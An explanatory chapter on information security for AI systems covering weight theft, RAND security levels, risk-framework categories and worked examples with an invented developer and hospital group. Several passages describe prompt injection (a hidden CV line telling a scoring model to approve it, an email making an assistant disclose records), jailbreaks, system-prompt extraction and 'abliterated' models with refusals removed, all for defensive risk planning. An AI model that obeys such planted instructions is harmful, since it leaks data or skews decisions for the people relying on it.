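# Information security of AI systems: risks, controls and governance frameworks

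## Information security and AI systems: the basic ideas

Information security is the protection of information, and of the systems that hold it, from unauthorised access, alteration, loss or disruption. Most of the measures that protect a bank's records, such as locks, encryption, careful hiring and working backups, also protect an AI system. AI adds new assets to protect, most importantly the trained model, and some weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, therefore treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity with a few risks of its own.

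The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) divides the aim of information security into three properties, and NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the same definition in its glossary.

- Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see or copy the information. A developer loses it when an outsider copies its model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.
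- Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. An attacker who slips malicious examples into a training dataset, which ETSI calls data poisoning, damages the integrity of the model that learns from it, without stealing anything.
- Availability means that people entitled to the information can reach it reliably and in time. A hospital's AI assistant that goes offline in the middle of a night shift fails on availability, even if every patient record stays secret and correct.

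These properties can conflict. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, and RAND points out that this limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that run it.

### Two invented organisations

This section uses two invented organisations as examples. The first is an AI developer whose model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model is a file of 2 trillion bytes (2 terabytes), which fits on a portable drive.

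That size is realistic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a Chinese model that anyone can download, also has one trillion parameters. File size depends on the storage format as much as on the parameter count. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, because Moonshot publishes the model in a compressed form. The invented developer or a thief could compress the developer's file in a similar way.

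The other invented organisation is a hospital group. Its AI assistant reads patient records and incoming email so that staff can ask for a case summary or a draft reply. The group rents access to the underlying model, which it did not train, through a cloud host, a company that runs models on its own machines for paying customers. The group is therefore a deployer, the usual term for an organisation that puts a model to use, rather than a developer, which builds one.

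### What needs protection, and who holds it

Lists of what an AI system contains vary with their purpose. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate about how Chinese companies might acquire American AI technology, named the things a rival would want: models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2025) added the interfaces and tool calls through which a model acts on other systems. The agency's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes further into daily operations. It urges organisations to keep inventories that also cover AI agents, access keys and the permissions of any AI feature embedded in other software, according to Farmer and Abutouq of the law firm Wilson Elser. Together, the lists come to seven assets.

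| Asset | What it is | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make a model work | The developer; the cloud host too, if it serves the model; a deployer only if it runs its own copy |
| Training data | The text, images and other examples from which the model learned | The developer and its data suppliers; a deployer holds any data it adds to adapt the model |
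| Research secrets | Unpublished methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems | The developer |
| Prompts and conversation logs | The instructions and questions that go into the model, and its answers | The deployer; often the cloud host for a period; sometimes the developer |
| Credentials | Passwords, access keys and other proofs of identity | All three, each for its own systems |
| Connected tools | Databases, mailboxes and programs that the model can read or operate | The deployer, or a supplier acting for it |
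| Computing hardware | The chips and servers on which the model trains and runs | The cloud host, or whoever owns the machines |

A model's weights are often stored in more than one place. AWS's *Data protection* describes how this works at Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS runs and the developer cannot access. The developer therefore never sees customers' prompts, and it has to rely on AWS to guard that copy.

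The company that holds conversation logs can change within months. According to AWS's *Data retention* page in June 2026, certain models were available only to customers who let AWS share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. By November, AWS had stopped this sharing. For three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it instead kept the prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff could review them. For another model, Claude Opus 4.8, it kept nothing. The hospital group's choice of model therefore determines whether AWS stores patient details, and a data map the group drew up in June could have been wrong by November.

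Research secrets are the hardest asset to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, finds them spread over code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and some are short enough to leak in a conversation. Unlike a stolen weight file, which gives the thief a working model at once, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That person can, however, keep using it on successive models.

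Holding an asset and answering for its safety are separate matters. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the work of a coalition on AI security, starts from the rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its main example is a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data after a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. CoSAI divides the accountability four ways:

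- The model's developer answers for how susceptible the model is, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud host answers for the barriers between customers that keep the damage contained.
- The firm that built the chatbot answers for checking inputs and for limiting which data the chatbot could reach.
- The organisation that deployed it answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may read and having a plan for incidents.

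A hospital group whose own staff had built the assistant would be responsible for both of the last two. The division is less clear in practice. CoSAI's own tables list many layers of a rented system as "shared" between customer and provider, so the contract still has to specify who does what.

### How AI differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software can be copied too, but an unusual amount of a model's value sits in a single file. RAND describes the weights as the product of everything expensive in training, including the computing, the data and the engineers' accumulated improvements. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who copies the weights avoids all of that spending and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture,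 which is the structure the weights fit into, from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes another difference by comparing how language models and databases handle text. A badly written web form can let a visitor type a command that the database then carries out. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the visitor's text in a form that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model receives its instructions and any outside text as one stream and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in the CV that tells the model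 to approve it, and the model may do so.

Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C doubts that these measures will ever fully prevent the attacks and recommends limiting the damage instead. A model processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. The hospital group's assistant reads both patient records and email from anyone, so it does not meet that standard unless the group separates the two jobs.

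The last difference is that a developer can watch for abuse and close accounts when it runs the model itself, but not when a stolen copy runs on someone else's machines. Anthropic used these measures when it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A stolen copy still refuses dangerous requests at first, because training puts that behavior into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, give an idea of how common such removal is. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the jargon for a model whose refusals have been removed.

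Some developers choose to publish their models' weights. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. Once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it against theft no longer has any value, as RAND notes. Integrity still matters, because people who download the model need to know that nobody has altered their copy.

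### Technical, organisational and misuse controls

A control is a safeguard that reduces a risk. The glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, lists management, personnel, operational and technical controls as the means of securing confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most of these concern people and procedures. For AI systems, it helps to sort controls slightly differently, with a separate category for harmful use of the model.

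- A technical control works through software, hardware or physical design. Encryption of the developer's weight file is one example, and a login that demands a code from the user's phone is another.
- An organisational control works through roles, rules, vetting, training, contracts or procedures. A routine that closes a departing employee's accounts on the last working day belongs here.
- A misuse control guards against harmful or forbidden use by people who have been given access. Examples are a cap on how many records one account can open in an hour, and a contract term that lets a developer ban an abusive customer.

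The misuse category overlaps with the others because the cap is a technical control and the contract term is an organisational one. How strong a control needs to be depends on the likely attacker. For model weights, RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker that the defences at each level should stop.

A single stolen password can involve all three kinds of control. Suppose a clerk at the hospital group types a password into a fake login page, and that evening a stranger uses it to open the assistant. By morning the stranger has asked for summaries of 4,000 patient records and saved them.

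The technical failure was allowing access with only a password. AWS advises its customers to require a second proof of identity on every account and to give users only the permissions their job requires. The organisational failure began months earlier, when the clerk moved from admissions to the supplies office and no manager withdrew the clerk's access to patient records. The misuse failure came last, when the assistant answered thousands of requests from one account in one night, with no limit and no alert. Misuse controls are mainly for authorised users, but the software can identify users only by their accounts, so a cap meant to prevent snooping by employees would also have limited the intruder.

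A second login step or a timely change of permissions would have prevented the loss, and a cap would have made it much smaller. The IT department can turn on the second login step, but managers and the personnel office have to keep permissions up to date, and someone who knows how many records a clerk needs in a shift has to set a sensible cap. Information security is therefore both technical and non-technical. A hospital group that recorded this event as an IT fault would probably fix only the login.

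Fortune (2026), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, described how a group of outsiders gained access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model they had no permission to use. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

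## Deciding what the risk category covers

Before choosing controls, an organisation has to decide what counts as information security in its risk register, which lists what could go wrong and who is responsible for each risk. Published frameworks define the category differently. One puts the theft of a model under the same heading as a customer's use of AI to hack a bank, while another lists them far apart. An organisation that copies a framework's list without checking what each category covers may end up with two teams working on the same problem, or no team working on it.

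### Two risks under one heading

A broad version of the category appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary companion to the agency's main AI framework that deals with generative AI and goes by the number AI 600-1. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The ninth is Information Security, and NIST put two different risks into it:

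- AI makes attacks on other people's systems easier, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically or by helping with malware and phishing.
- AI systems are themselves targets. They give attackers more places to strike, and an attack may take the system offline or compromise its training data, code or weights.

A criminal who uses the hypothetical developer's model to write malware harms other people and leaves the developer's own systems intact, while an employee who steals the weight file harms the developer. NIST's suggested actions for the entry cover both kinds of case, and each action has a code that an organisation can copy into its own plans.

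| NIST's code | Suggested action, in brief | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-001 | Add generative AI systems to the organisation's inventory | AI as a target |
| GV-6.1-004 | Write security requirements into contracts with suppliers | AI as a target |
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess threats such as backdoors, data breaches and model theft | AI as a target |
| MG-4.3-003 | Report incidents as the law requires, for instance under HIPAA, the US health privacy law | AI as a target |
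| MS-2.6-006 | Check how the system handles requests for help with cyberattacks, extortion or weapons | Attacks on others |
| MS-2.7-007 | Attack the system on purpose (red-teaming) to see whether it resists prompt injection and data poisoning, and whether it will write malicious code | Both |
| MG-1.3-001 | Document the trade-offs in releasing a model, and consider releasing it in stages | Both |

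NIST applied its tags loosely, so searching the document for the Information Security tag won't produce a reliable work plan. NIST gave the tag to an action on correcting representational bias in a model's output, but not to one on red-teaming for leaked training data and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). The tag is also missing from the action on keeping spare copies of model weights, which NIST tagged only for harmful bias.

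The list also has gaps because, as NIST acknowledges, the working group behind it concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. Only one suggested action mentions model theft. NIST also limited the profile to risks it had evidence of in July 2024, so an organisation using the entry now should treat it as a minimum.

Several losses that a security manager would expect to find under Information Security appear elsewhere in the same document. Leaks of health or other personal data come under Data Privacy, exposure of trade secrets comes under Intellectual Property, and poor vetting of suppliers has a separate entry. In a footnote, NIST offers an optional way to group the twelve risks, which places Information Security under misuse by humans. That grouping fits writing malware better than it fits leaking a file by accident.

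NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile has since distinguished securing AI systems from thwarting AI-enabled attacks, according to its announcement of the draft. NIST has also drafted separate guidelines on the deliberate misuse of powerful models, including for cyberattacks.

### Security as a property of the system

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the main framework, lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Typical security concerns are poisoned data, inputs designed to fool the model, and the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of models or training data through the points where users connect. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected events and return to normal. NIST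 also includes misuse under resilience, which it extends to unexpected or adversarial use of the model.

The hospital group can test one aspect of security as a property on a given day by checking whether its assistant lets one user read another's conversations. A risk entry describes a possible event, its likelihood and its consequences, and someone must decide how much of that risk to accept. The property also covers fewer attacks against outsiders than the risk category does. A developer could protect its own machines perfectly while its customers used the model to rob banks. The system would then meet NIST's description of secure, but hardly its description of resilient.

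The property is probably more useful than AI 600-1 to a buyer or an auditor, because they can turn it into acceptance tests. AI 600-1 is the better starting point for a risk register, as long as the organisation separates its two halves.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In August 2026, the online edition still carried a notice of the revision, and no version 2.0 had appeared there. The notice mentions the White House's July 2025 request to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns security. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 release of AI 600-1, with no successor. The newest item on the page was an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. An organisation that cites the AI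 RMF or AI 600-1 should record the version and date.

### Other lists, other boundaries

*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, introduces the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its Privacy & Security domain has one subdomain for leaks, including the loss of confidential intellectual property, and another for attacks on AI systems, their development tools and their hardware. The use of AI to attack others falls under a different domain, Malicious Actors, and a model's own capacity for cyber-offence falls under a third, on the safety and failures of AI systems. Theft of model weights has no subdomain of its own. It fits both Privacy & Security subdomains, as a loss of intellectual property and as an attack on an AI system, so users of the repository have to pick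 one and use it consistently.

The repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. This helps distinguish leaks that cause the same kind of harm but need largely different controls, such as a model repeating a patient's name from its training data and an employee selling that name to a newspaper.

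How a security team defines the risk category changes the incident counts it reports to the board. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has used MIT's domains to sort its cases. One count had 76 incidents under Privacy & Security and 283 under Malicious Actors. The 283 is not a reliable count of cyberattacks, because software sorted the cases and Malicious Actors also includes scams and disinformation. But a team that reported only the 76 would leave out the domain that includes AI-assisted hacking.

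IBM's *AI risk atlas* groups risks by where they originate. Its "non-technical risks" group covers legal compliance, governance and effects on society, with entries such as unclear legal accountability and unrepresentative risk testing. The paper *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) gives the example of licence terms that restrict how an organisation may use a model. The name could suggest risks that people and procedures have to deal with, such as a careless employee, but IBM doesn't use it that way. Exposing personal information is outside the group, under privacy. Misuse is also outside the group, and IBM divides it into headings such as dangerous use and improper usage.

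The label therefore describes where a risk comes from, not how to fix it. In the earlier stolen-password case, the clerk's outdated access was an organisational failure, but IBM's scheme would class the exposure of patient records as a privacy risk. An organisation that sent every "non-technical" entry to its lawyers and everything else to its engineers would leave staff vetting and permissions to the wrong people or to nobody.

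TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, describes three classes of risk. Inherent risks lie in the technology, application risks arise from its use, and derivative risks are wider effects such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where an organisation uses the AI, how capable the system is and how widely it is used.

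According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, version 1.0 puts theft and tampering under models and algorithms, leakage under data security, and the use of AI for cyberattacks under application risks. Version 2.0 adds the derivative class but keeps the overall structure, so it probably classifies these risks the same way.

TC260's framework is useful mainly because it follows its list of risks with both technical and managerial measures for addressing them. Version 1.0 (TC260, 2024) introduced this pairing, and version 2.0 keeps it, with one section on technical measures and another on safety guidelines for each stage of a system's life. The approach is worth copying even where the Chinese framework does not apply.

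| List | Theft and leakage | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 600-1 | Weights under Information Security; personal data under Data Privacy; trade secrets under Intellectual Property | Hacking under Information Security; help with weapons of mass destruction in its own entry |
| NIST, main framework | The "secure" part of "secure and resilient" | The "resilient" part |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Privacy & Security | Malicious Actors |
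| IBM | Personal information under Privacy | Misuse |
| TC260, version 1.0 | Theft under models and algorithms; leakage under data security | Application risks |

An organisation does not have to commit permanently to one of these lists. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* documents a tool that links entries in IBM's list to matching entries in lists from NIST and MIT. A hospital group can keep its own short list and use links like these when a regulator or customer wants risks described in another framework's terms.

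### A category of its own, or a safeguard for the others

Some frameworks for developers of the most capable models list information security as a mitigation rather than a risk. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, since superseded, Google DeepMind treated preventing weight theft as one of two kinds of protection against misuse. The other was safeguards on the model in service, such as training it to refuse and filtering requests. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It lists cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation as risks, and includes security among the mitigations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers safety and security in a single chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code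 of Practice*.

This arrangement makes sense because conclusions about other risks can depend on security. The invented developer might conclude that its model poses little risk of helping anyone build a biological weapon, because the model refuses harmful requests and the developer bans abusive accounts. Neither safeguard protects against misuse of a stolen copy, so the conclusion holds only if nobody steals the weights. Data poisoning can similarly undermine assessments of accuracy, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) calls data security a "critical enabler" at every stage of a system's life.

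A safeguard justified by a single risk applies only where that risk exists. If the only reason to guard the weights is to prevent dangerous misuse, a developer whose model has no dangerous abilities has no reason to guard them, however valuable they are to a competitor. The hospital group's patient records would not be covered at all. Also, when six risk assessments each assume that the weights are safe, each author can assume that one of the others has secured them.

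A separate category gives the work an owner, a budget and an entry that someone has to update. Slattery, lead author of the MIT repository, gave this example in an interview with MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy. Slattery said that an organisation that knows attacks on AI systems are a risk can respond with security protocols or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured effect, but it fits how budgets usually work.

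Most organisations should use both approaches. The register has an information security category, and every other entry that relies on a security control needs only one extra line to name that control. The developer's entry on biological weapons, for example, would list the assumption that nobody has taken the weights. If a test then shows that an engineer could copy them unnoticed, the head of security has to tell the owner of the biological weapons entry, who reopens the assessment.

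The category is best divided into two entries, a protection entry for losses from the organisation's own assets and a misuse entry for harm that people with access do to others. The entries need different skills and usually different owners, but they should stay under one heading because the same incident often involves both. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises well-known catalogues of AI threats for poorly covering this connection, in which harmful content can both result from an attack on a model and help cause one.

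### A test for borderline cases

Three questions are enough to place most incidents.

1. What did the organisation lose? Name the asset, and say whether its confidentiality, integrity or availability suffered. A loss puts the case in the protection entry. If the organisation lost nothing but someone used its AI to do harm, the case goes in the misuse entry.
2. Did the person have permission? Ask about the human being who gave the instruction, since the account may belong to someone else. If the person had no permission, start with controls on access. If the person had permission and abused it, start with limits on what that permission allows.
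3. Who can fix it? That person owns the entry. Where a stolen copy is beyond recall, the owner is whoever could have prevented the theft.

The advice to ask about the human being matters most for prompt injection. When a stranger's email makes the hospital group's assistant disclose a record, the assistant uses a legitimate account and permissions, but the stranger only had permission to send an email.

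A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. NIST explains the term under violent and hateful content and says the problem also bears on four other entries, including Information Security. The trade publication MeriTalk, reporting on a later NIST document, described jailbreaking as a misuse technique. The test classifies a jailbreak more definitely, according to its result. If one of the developer's customers obtains instructions for making a poison, the developer has lost none of its assets and the customer had permission to use the model, so this is misuse for the developer to fix. If an employee of the hospital group uses the same trick to read a colleague's medical file, the group has lost confidentiality. That case belongs under the protection entry, and the group can fix it by preventing the assistant from opening files the employee isn't allowed to see.

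A **leaked prompt** can mean two things. A nurse may paste a patient's history into a chatbot that the hospital group has not approved. The nurse had permission to read the history but not to send it there, and the group can fix the problem with a clear rule and an approved tool that works just as well. Or a user may get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that its builders wrote. This is also a breach of confidentiality, but it does little damage unless the instructions contain a secret such as a password, which the builders can remove. Both cases belong in the protection entry, but only the nurse's is likely to involve the privacy officer.

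An engineer at an AI developer is allowed to work with a model's weight file but not to take it home, and copies it to a portable drive. The developer has lost the confidentiality of its most valuable asset, and the head of security is responsible for this risk. A competitor might instead use distillation, training its own model on the answers it gets from a paid account. This still counts as a loss under the protection entry, but the competitor had permission to ask questions, so the relevant controls are limits on use.

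**A customer's use of AI for hacking.** A developer's customer uses the model to find a weakness in a bank's website and steal account details. The bank has suffered an ordinary breach and must repair its site. For the developer this is misuse, because it has lost nothing and the customer had a valid account with it. The developer can close the customer's account and look for others that behave similarly. The test agrees with MIT's division here but differs from AI 600-1, which puts this case and the stolen file under one entry.

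**An open-weight release.** A developer that publishes its weights deliberately gives up their confidentiality and lets everyone download them. There is no security failure to fix, and nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards. Under the test, the release therefore belongs in neither entry. It is a decision for senior management to make beforehand, with misuse as one of the main considerations. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context, and NIST similarly suggests a staged release. Sheehan and Singer report that officials and experts in China also worry about the abuse of open models. If an employee put the weights online without approval, that would be a leak and would belong in the protection entry.

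The test works less well for incidents with several stages. Someone might steal a password, use the account to jailbreak the model and then attack a third party. Each stage has its own remedy, so recording them separately is better than arguing over which was the real incident.

### A scope for the two organisations

The table applies these rules to the developer and the hospital group. It lists one main kind of control for each risk, although most risks will need more than one kind in practice. It also gives each risk a single owner, identified by job title, as CoSAI does for the components of an AI system. A smaller organisation could give several of these jobs to one person.

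| Organisation | Risk | Register entry | Main kind of control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Someone copies the weight file | Protection | Technical | Head of security |
| Developer | Research secrets leak through documents or conversation | Protection | Organisational | Head of research |
| Developer | Someone tampers with the training data | Protection | Technical | Head of training data |
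| Developer | A competitor copies the model from its answers | Protection | Misuse | Head of abuse prevention |
| Developer | A customer uses the model for hacking | Misuse | Misuse | Head of abuse prevention |
| Developer | A jailbreak produces dangerous instructions | Misuse | Misuse | Head of abuse prevention |
| Developer | Harm follows from publishing the weights | Neither: a release decision | Organisational | Chief executive |
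| Hospital group | An intruder logs in with a stolen password | Protection | Technical | Head of IT security |
| Hospital group | A stranger's email makes the assistant disclose records | Protection | Technical | Manager of the assistant |
| Hospital group | An employee pastes patient details into an unapproved chatbot | Protection | Organisational | Privacy officer |
| Hospital group | An employee looks up patients out of curiosity | Protection | Misuse | Privacy officer |
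| Hospital group | The cloud host keeps conversations longer than agreed | Protection | Organisational | Head of purchasing |
| Hospital group | The assistant goes offline during a shift | Protection | Technical | Head of IT operations |
| Hospital group | An employee uses the assistant to write false insurance claims | Misuse | Misuse | Manager of the assistant |
| Hospital group | Criminals use someone else's AI to write phishing emails to staff | Neither: the general cybersecurity register | Organisational | Head of IT security |

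## Theft of model weights and research secrets, and the level of protection to aim for

The invented developer's risk register now has separate entries for the theft of its weight file and the leak of its research secrets, but neither includes a target level of protection. No developer has the resources to stop every attacker, so it has to decide which ones to try to stop. RAND's two reports, one on each asset, can help with that choice.

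### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

For its report on model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It listed 38 routes, in nine groups, that an attacker could use to steal weights or get closer to them. A route made the list if RAND found evidence that it had worked against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that remain secret.

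| Group | Routes | An example in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The attacker exploits a known flaw in software that the developer has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | An employee gives a password to a caller who pretends to be from the IT department |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Someone has built a hidden way past the login into the login product itself |
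| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt makes the machine that runs the model execute the attacker's code |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | A receiver picks up signals that a computer gives off while it works |
| Physical access | 7 | A visitor plugs a small device into an office computer |
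| Supply chain attacks | 3 | The attacker tampers with a code library that the developer uses in its own software |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A rival bribes an engineer, or gets its own candidate hired |

Some of these attacks need little money or ingenuity. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

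Each group can offer a separate way in, so money spent on one does not make up for neglecting another. Even if a developer encrypted its weight file perfectly, an attacker could still steal the model by finding a forgotten copy or bribing an engineer who is in debt.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to what they can spend on a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

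| Class | Typical attackers | Staff | Time | Budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
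| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The attacker classes differ in more than budget. An OC4 attacker also has legal cover at home and can intercept communications, and the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year. An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal group but starts with access. RAND put insiders and criminal groups in one class because defending against them costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap.

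RAND words the levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for, though at SL4 this covers only most of their standard operations. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

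Each level includes the requirements of those below it. SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users.

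A security level is of little use unless it applies everywhere the weights are. RAND considers five settings: training, research, the developer's own use, service to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. If the hospital group stopped renting the developer's model and ran a copy in its own server room, that room would need the same security level as the developer's data centre.

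### How much weight the estimates can bear

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is roughly the chance that a single operation brings the attacker closer to the weights, assuming that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security and that the attacker is the member of its class best suited to the job. RAND generally introduces a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it addresses. Eight routes score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that worries only about criminals can leave them aside.

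The score describes a single operation, so the overall risk can be high even when the score is low. If an attack has a 5% chance of success and 20 groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

The numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND showed them draft scores, held workshops, and settled on what it describes as a conceptual centre of mass, because some answers were ranges or remarks that could not be averaged. It overruled experts only where known attacks contradicted them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely about spying, physical intrusion and state attackers. They disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder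 an OC5 operation. Developers can therefore rely on the SL1 and SL2 lists with some confidence, but SL4 and SL5 are better treated as informed proposals.

RAND gives reasons to think the scores are too low. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who counts only public cases will underestimate states. RAND also assumed a foreign attacker working in secret, and a developer whose own government might raid its offices would be harder to protect.

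The scores also predate the hacking ability of current AI. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

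RAND classifies attackers by their staff, time and money, and a strong AI model reduces how much of each an attack requires. A cautious developer should assume that a professional working alone with such a model can now do some of what RAND expected from a team of ten, at least in attacks through software. AI probably helps less with bribing an engineer or breaking into a building. Defenders can use the same tools, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, but a defender has to protect against all nine of RAND's groups of attack methods.

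### Research secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to research secrets in July 2026. They reprinted the attacker classes unchanged and based their estimates mainly on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, so this report does not account for the latest AI hacking either. They found 44 routes in the same nine groups. Most carry over from the weights report, but six are specific to secrets:

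- risks from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Human, physical and hard-to-reach network routes make up 25 of the 44, compared with 15 of the 38 for weights. Part of the increase comes from RAND dividing these groups more finely, but the experts also consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat, which suggests that the increase is partly real.

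Model weights in a two-terabyte file are easier to guard than research secrets. Security staff might notice that much data leaving the network, but not a researcher revealing a method at a conference. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, as RAND expects from SL2 upwards, but it can't confine a training method that its researchers use every day. The company can close a departing researcher's accounts, but the researcher will still remember the methods. Outsiders can also work out some methods from a model's answers, its speed or the company's marketing.

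Even the most valuable secrets can be easy to steal. Workshop participants said that an idea as transformative as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Even OC1 attackers have several routes available, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

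Such secrets can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is a cut to roughly a third each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore get about three times as much from the chips it already owns. Many individual secrets are worth much less, because other laboratories discover them independently within weeks.

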